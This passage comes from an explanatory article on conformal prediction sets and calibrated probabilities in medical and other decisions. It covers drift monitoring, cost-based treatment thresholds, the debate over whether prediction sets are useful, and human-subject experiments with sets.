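The error is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the threshold settles only where about one set in ten misses the true label.

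If nonconformity scores lie between 0 and 1, the share of misses over T cases differs from α by at most (1 + η)/(ηT). With η = 0.05, this bound is 21/T, so for α = 0.1 the miss rate after 2,100 cases must be between 9% and 11%. The proof doesn't assume exchangeability or any probability model, so the bound holds for any sequence of cases.

But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. With a constant step size, the threshold keeps moving up and down even when the data don't change, and at its extremes the prediction sets contain every label or none. Shrinking the steps over time steadies the threshold but slows its response to later changes. The method also needs the true label of every case, so if complications take a month to appear, the threshold is always a month behind.

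A simpler option for gradual change is to give recent calibration cases more weight. The loss of coverage is at most the weighted average of how far each calibration case is from being exchangeable with the new one. If that distance is 0.1 for 800 old cases and 0 for 200 recent ones, coverage could fall by up to eight percentage points with equal weights. Cutting each old case's weight to a fifth reduces this limit to 4.4 points.

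| Remedy | Change it corrects | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| New conformal threshold | Any lasting change | 9 at the very least for 90%, about 1,000 for stable coverage |
| New isotonic map | Any lasting change | About 1,000 |
| New intercept | A constant shift in log-odds | About 500 at a 10% event rate |
| Base-rate adjustment | Base rate | None if the new rate is known |
| Separate class thresholds | Base rate | None |
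| Likelihood-ratio weights | Inputs | None, but it needs new cases' features |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Any, including continuing change | One for every case |

### Noticing the change in use

A hospital can compare the number of events each month with the sum of the predicted risks. If 100 patients have a risk of 35% and 100 have a risk of 45%, it should expect 80 events, with a standard deviation of √(22.75 + 24.75) = 6.9. About 95% of months should then have between 67 and 93 events. The comparison should also cover separate bands of predicted risk, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. Fewer events than predicted doesn't always mean the model is wrong, since doctors may have prevented some by acting on its predictions.

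Coverage is just as easy to track once the labels arrive. Over 500 cases, coverage at a 90% target has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a result of 84% is a clear warning. Over 100 cases, the standard deviation is 3 points, and 84% could be chance.

If a monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a test that avoids this problem. The hospital compares each new labelled case with all earlier ones to get a conformal p-value, p. It starts a running total at 1 and multiplies it by 2(1 − p) after each case, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the total by 1.8 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2. If the cases are exchangeable, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts.

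With this simple multiplier, the total typically shrinks by about a quarter per case while nothing is wrong, so after a long quiet period it could take many unusual cases to reach 100. More powerful versions exist. All of them need independent p-values, and the p-values aren't independent if the hospital compares every new case with the same fixed calibration set.

*Beyond Heuristics* (Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that predict chemical toxicity, describes wider intervals and fewer single-label sets as signs that exchangeability has failed. Both can be checked without knowing the true labels of the new cases. The skin-lesion model's share of single-label sets, for example, fell from 51% to 26%. But the pancreatic model gave almost every new tumour a single label even though its coverage was ten points below target. A hospital that monitors only the sets could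 miss such a failure, so it should also collect outcomes for a random sample of its patients.

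## When does a decision need a probability, and when a set of labels?

Even with a reliable probability or prediction set, what a doctor should do also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Acting on a probability

Let c be the cost of treating a patient who doesn't have the disease, and m the cost of leaving a patient who has it untreated. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and no treatment has an expected cost of pm. Treatment is the cheaper choice when

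p > c / (c + m).

If treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1 and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 9, the threshold for treatment is 0.1. For a patient with p = 0.15, the expected loss is 0.85 with treatment and 1.35 without, so the doctor should treat.

Suppose the doctor sees only a prediction set, built with the earlier rule that keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.28. The set contains only "no disease". Among 100 patients like this one, 15 have the disease, so sending them all home costs 135 and treating them all costs 85. A doctor who follows the sets will wrongly send home every patient whose risk is between 10% and 28%.

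The conformal method met its 90% coverage target here, which counts a missing "disease" label and a missing "no disease" label as equally bad. An analyst could set a separate threshold with 99% coverage for "disease", which would put that label in more sets, or use conformal risk control to give its omission nine times the weight. But both methods control an average error rate, so they would put the cut-off at 0.1 only by chance. An analyst who sets it at 0.1 by hand is applying the probability rule, which needs calibrated probabilities.

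The relative harm of each outcome also matters when there are more than two classes. In a comment on a blog post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, a reader compares two people on probation. One has a 10% risk of a violent offence and an 80% risk of a non-violent one. The other's risks are 20% and 5%. If a violent offence is five times as bad as a non-violent one, the first person is the greater concern (1.3 against 1.05). If it is ten times as bad, the second is (2.05 against 1.8). The 0.28 rule would label the first person "non-violent" and the second "no crime" in either case.

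A model's calibrated probability is a safe guide only when the doctor has no relevant information that the model lacks, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Suppose the patient at 15% has a normal result on a test that the model didn't use, and among patients with this score, normal results are three times as common in those without the disease as in those with it. The odds fall from 3/17 to 1/17 and the risk to 5.6%, so the doctor shouldn't treat. The doctor couldn't make this update from a set of labels alone, because it doesn't include a probability.

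### Why two-class sets carry little information

Anyone who knows the probability and the threshold can work out the set, but the set isn't enough to recover the probability. With the threshold above, a two-class set shows only whether the risk is below 28%, above 72% or in between.

In a comment on another of Hullman's posts, *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, a reader defends the middle group as "too close to call", an invitation to think harder about those cases. That is sensible, but the costs should determine where the middle group begins and ends. Suppose a further test always shows whether the patient has the disease and costs 0.4. Testing is better than sending the patient home when 9p > 0.4, and better than immediate treatment when 1 − p > 0.4. The doctor should therefore order the test for risks between 4.4% and 60%. The conformal rule would order it between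 28% and 72%, and 28% is far too high a starting point for a disease so costly to miss.

With many labels, sets are more informative and good probabilities are harder to get. Hullman and colleagues cite a result that the number of cases needed to jointly calibrate all the class probabilities grows exponentially with the number of classes.

### Tasks that suit sets

**Shortlists.** A botanist who can't remember 8,000 species may recognise the right one in a list of five. Ding and colleagues simulated two kinds of user for their plant and animal photographs. One always picks the true label if the set contains it, so this user's accuracy for each species equals its coverage. The other picks a label from the set at random, so with five labels this user is right at most a fifth of the time. Adding labels can only help the first user, but it quickly hurts the second. Real users are somewhere between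 the two, so an analyst can't decide how long the list should be from coverage alone.

Software can act on a case when its prediction set has one label and send the other cases to an expert. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) designs a nonconformity score that produces single-label sets more often, though the sets are slightly larger on average. Coverage doesn't guarantee the accuracy of those single labels, so someone still has to check it.

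Suppose a company sorts documents into 50 categories and promises a customer that its shortlist of categories will include the right one for 95% of documents. The promise is about an average over all documents, which is what marginal coverage provides as long as the new documents resemble the calibration documents.

Such a contract should specify the right quantity. Wheeler (2024), in *conformal sets and setting recall*, explains that conformal sets can fix recall for a class but not precision. Recall is the share of the class's cases whose sets include its label. Precision is the share of cases with that label in their sets that belong to the class. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a complication, 95% recall means that the sets flag about 19 of them. The sets might also flag 40 or even 400 patients without the complication and still meet the guarantee.

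The usual conformal guarantee also requires the user to choose the coverage level before seeing the prediction set. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees seven diagnoses in a 99% set and would rather accept 98% coverage to get three. The paper's method uses e-values to allow this choice, and guarantees that the true error rate divided by the stated one is at most 1 on average. Its sets are slightly larger than the usual ones at any given level.

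### The dispute over usefulness

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that conformal guarantees help with decisions. As Hullman summarises the argument, people want coverage for the case in front of them, and a marginal guarantee doesn't provide it. Decisions based on the predictions also change the outcomes, so new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Recht also complains that researchers care more about proving coverage than about making sets useful, since even two calibration cases can give a 95% guarantee. With so few cases, a label set meets that guarantee only by including every label.

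Recht's most ambitious claim is that with recourse, meaning the chance to correct a bad decision later, single predictions followed by corrections are nearly as good as the best possible policy. If a doctor can change the treatment when it fails, Recht argues, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct".

Hullman accepts the limitations but disagrees with that conclusion. A hurried doctor looking at a photograph of a rash might see a diagnosis in the set that they would not have thought of. The size of the set also roughly shows how uncertain the model is. Hullman adds that Recht overlooks versions of conformal prediction with guarantees for each class, and that the value of a set depends on what the doctor would have used instead.

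The argument from recourse seems too broad, because a doctor can replace a skin cream after a month but can't undo an operation. The argument also depends on what counts as a single prediction. In a comment on the post, the statistician Andrew Gelman asks whether a model that gives someone a 60% chance of voting for a candidate predicts 0.6 or "yes". If the answer is 0.6, Recht's argument favours probabilities over sets, and if it is "yes", the prediction omits information that a high-stakes decision needs. Recht's point about exchangeability is sound, but it applies equally to isotonic regression, because treatment also changes event rates.

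Some methods make the guarantee more specific without promising coverage for each individual. In *Self-Consistent Conformal Prediction*, van der Laan and Alaa (2024) observe that people usually take the same action when the prediction is the same. Their method, which is for numerical outcomes, gives a Venn-Abers prediction and an interval whose coverage holds among cases with that prediction, and therefore among cases given the same action.

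Hullman and colleagues (2025) identify a more basic difficulty. Someone with no other information has one best way to use a calibrated probability, but no single best way to use a set, because a set doesn't rank its members. Suppose three diagnoses have overall frequencies of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set contains only the second and third. One doctor splits 95% between them in proportion to their frequencies, giving 63% and 32%, and leaves 5% for the first. Another treats the two as equally likely. The two doctors may well choose different treatments, and the first has also misread 95% coverage as the probability that this particular set contains the correct diagnosis.

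A very cautious doctor can choose the action whose worst outcome, among the labels in the set, is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this is the best strategy for someone who knows only the set and wants to limit the worst case. With a loss of 1 for treating a healthy patient and 9 for not treating a sick one, the doctor treats everyone whose set contains both labels. If the sets keep labels with a probability of at least 0.02, the doctor treats even a patient with a 3% risk, although the average loss is 0.97 with treatment and 0.27 without. This caution may be reasonable for a single grave decision, but the extra losses add up when it is routine.

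### Experiments with people

In an early test, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) found that sets of labels helped people more than the model's top label alone. Very large sets were unhelpful, and people preferred a version that left some cases entirely to them. But the experiments had only 120 participants, and later researchers criticised the small groups and hand-picked images.

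Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a larger, preregistered trial. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and to either no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set. They matched the target coverage of the conformal sets to the measured coverage of the top-three lists, and showed participants no probabilities. The last two columns give the gain in average accuracy from conformal sets, in standard deviations between participants.

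| Task | Model's top label correct | Average size of conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs, 20 labels | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments, 10 labels | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in sentences, 20 labels | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains were statistically significant. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. Conformal sets didn't consistently make people faster.

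The trial can't show whether people benefited from sets that varied in size or just from shorter lists. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with conformal sets averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%, so length matters. People gained most when the set held a single label.

On the emotion and name tasks, the model's top label was right more often than the people it assisted, so using the model alone would have been more accurate. Participants also read on the screen, "There is a 94% probability the answer is one of" the labels listed, which is the misreading of coverage described earlier.

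In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) used a harder task with 1,000 possible labels. They divided 600 people equally among four conditions: no help, the model's top label, its top ten labels, and a 95% conformal set. Only the top-one and top-ten displays included the model's probabilities. Each person labelled 16 images, 12 of them distorted with effects such as blur, frost or snow.

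Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. These results varied widely between kinds of image. "Hard" images are those for which the model gave the true label a low probability.

| Images | Average set size | No help | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
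| Distorted, easy | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Conformal sets compared best with the other displays on hard images. On hard distorted images, the sets contained the true label 90% of the time, while a top-ten list contained it for 60% of the images with smaller sets and 20% of those with larger sets. The conformal sets gained this advantage by growing to dozens of labels, and people did no better with 91 labels than with no help. On easy distorted images, the longer lists seem to have hindered people.

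The sets kept their high coverage even though the distorted images weren't exchangeable with the calibration images. Hullman, who took part in the research, says in the post on this experiment that the results apply best where sets hold up better than other displays under unexpected changes, but doubts that anyone could be confident in advance that they would.

Equal coverage across groups may not make people's decisions fairer. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell and colleagues report experiments in which giving people prediction sets led to unequal outcomes between groups. Equalizing coverage made the inequality worse, while equalizing set size reduced it. A likely reason is that the group that is harder for the model to classify needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets help people less.

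Other researchers let people choose only from the labels in the set. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which people were more accurate under this restriction than when they could choose any label. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the approach by also selecting which experts to ask about each case. Its method produced more correct answers than the same procedure with fixed-length lists.

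None of these experiments compared conformal sets with recalibrated probabilities. The evidence favours sets over lists of fixed length, at least when the sets are short, but it doesn't show whether a hospital's doctors would do better with a set or with a good probability. Cresswell's and Zhang's participants were also members of the public working on everyday material.

### When sets include labels that no expert chose

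*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction sets with specialists' judgements. The researchers used microscope images of cervical smears taken at a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts each labelled 438 test images as normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality or artefact. The researchers combined three neural networks with three conformal methods: sets based on 1 − p, adaptive sets and regularised sets.

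At a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of the images, depending on the combination. But on average, 18% to 37% of the labels in a set were ones that none of the four experts had chosen. The sets also left out some labels that an expert had chosen, and they matched the experts' full list for only about a third of the images.

Hagos and colleagues warn that doctors may assume every label in a set is a serious possibility. That is a fair warning about how people read sets, but the guarantee concerns only the true label, so unlikely labels in a set don't violate it. The experts also agreed only modestly with one another, so their lists are an uncertain standard. Sets with fewer labels would have missed the majority label more often. With an 80% target and sets based on 1 − p, experts had chosen about 85% of the labels in an average set, but only 68% to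 71% of sets contained the majority label.

All three networks fell short of the target with this method at both levels. One possible reason is that high-grade abnormalities made up 9% of the test images but only 4% of the calibration images. The results also weaken the case for treating a large set as a warning that an image is unfamiliar. When the researchers added noise to the images, the sets grew for only one network. When they used bone marrow images instead, the sets grew only for a different network.

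### Matching the method to the decision

The table applies when the calibration cases resemble the new ones. The choice among calibrators also depends on the sample sizes and test results given earlier.

| Decision | Method | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treat or don't treat, with known costs and a risk curve of unknown shape | Isotonic regression | About 1,000 calibration cases or more, and enough near the treatment threshold |
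| The same decision with a few hundred cases, or with a simple error in the risks | A smoother calibrator, such as Platt scaling on log-odds or beta calibration | The curve must roughly fit the error |
| A risk estimate for which a 0 or 1 would do damage, or whose fragility the user needs to see | Venn-Abers | The width of the pair isn't a confidence interval for the risk |
| Fill a fixed number of places with the highest-risk patients | No correction | Only the order matters, and isotonic regression can create ties |
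| Any decision with a model that separate test cases show to be well calibrated | No correction | A correction could add more error than it removes |
| Treat, test further or send home, with two classes | A calibrated probability with two cut-offs | The costs determine both cut-offs |
| Pick one of many labels with a person's help | Conformal sets, tuned to be small | The person must be able to recognise the right label |
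| Act automatically on clear cases among many classes and pass on the rest | Conformal sets | Check the accuracy of single labels separately |
| Rarely leave out one particular class | Conformal sets with a threshold for each class | Enough calibration cases of that class; precision isn't guaranteed |
| Meet a contract on the overall share of sets with the true label | Conformal sets with a coverage level fixed in advance | A raised threshold if the promise must hold for a single calibration set |
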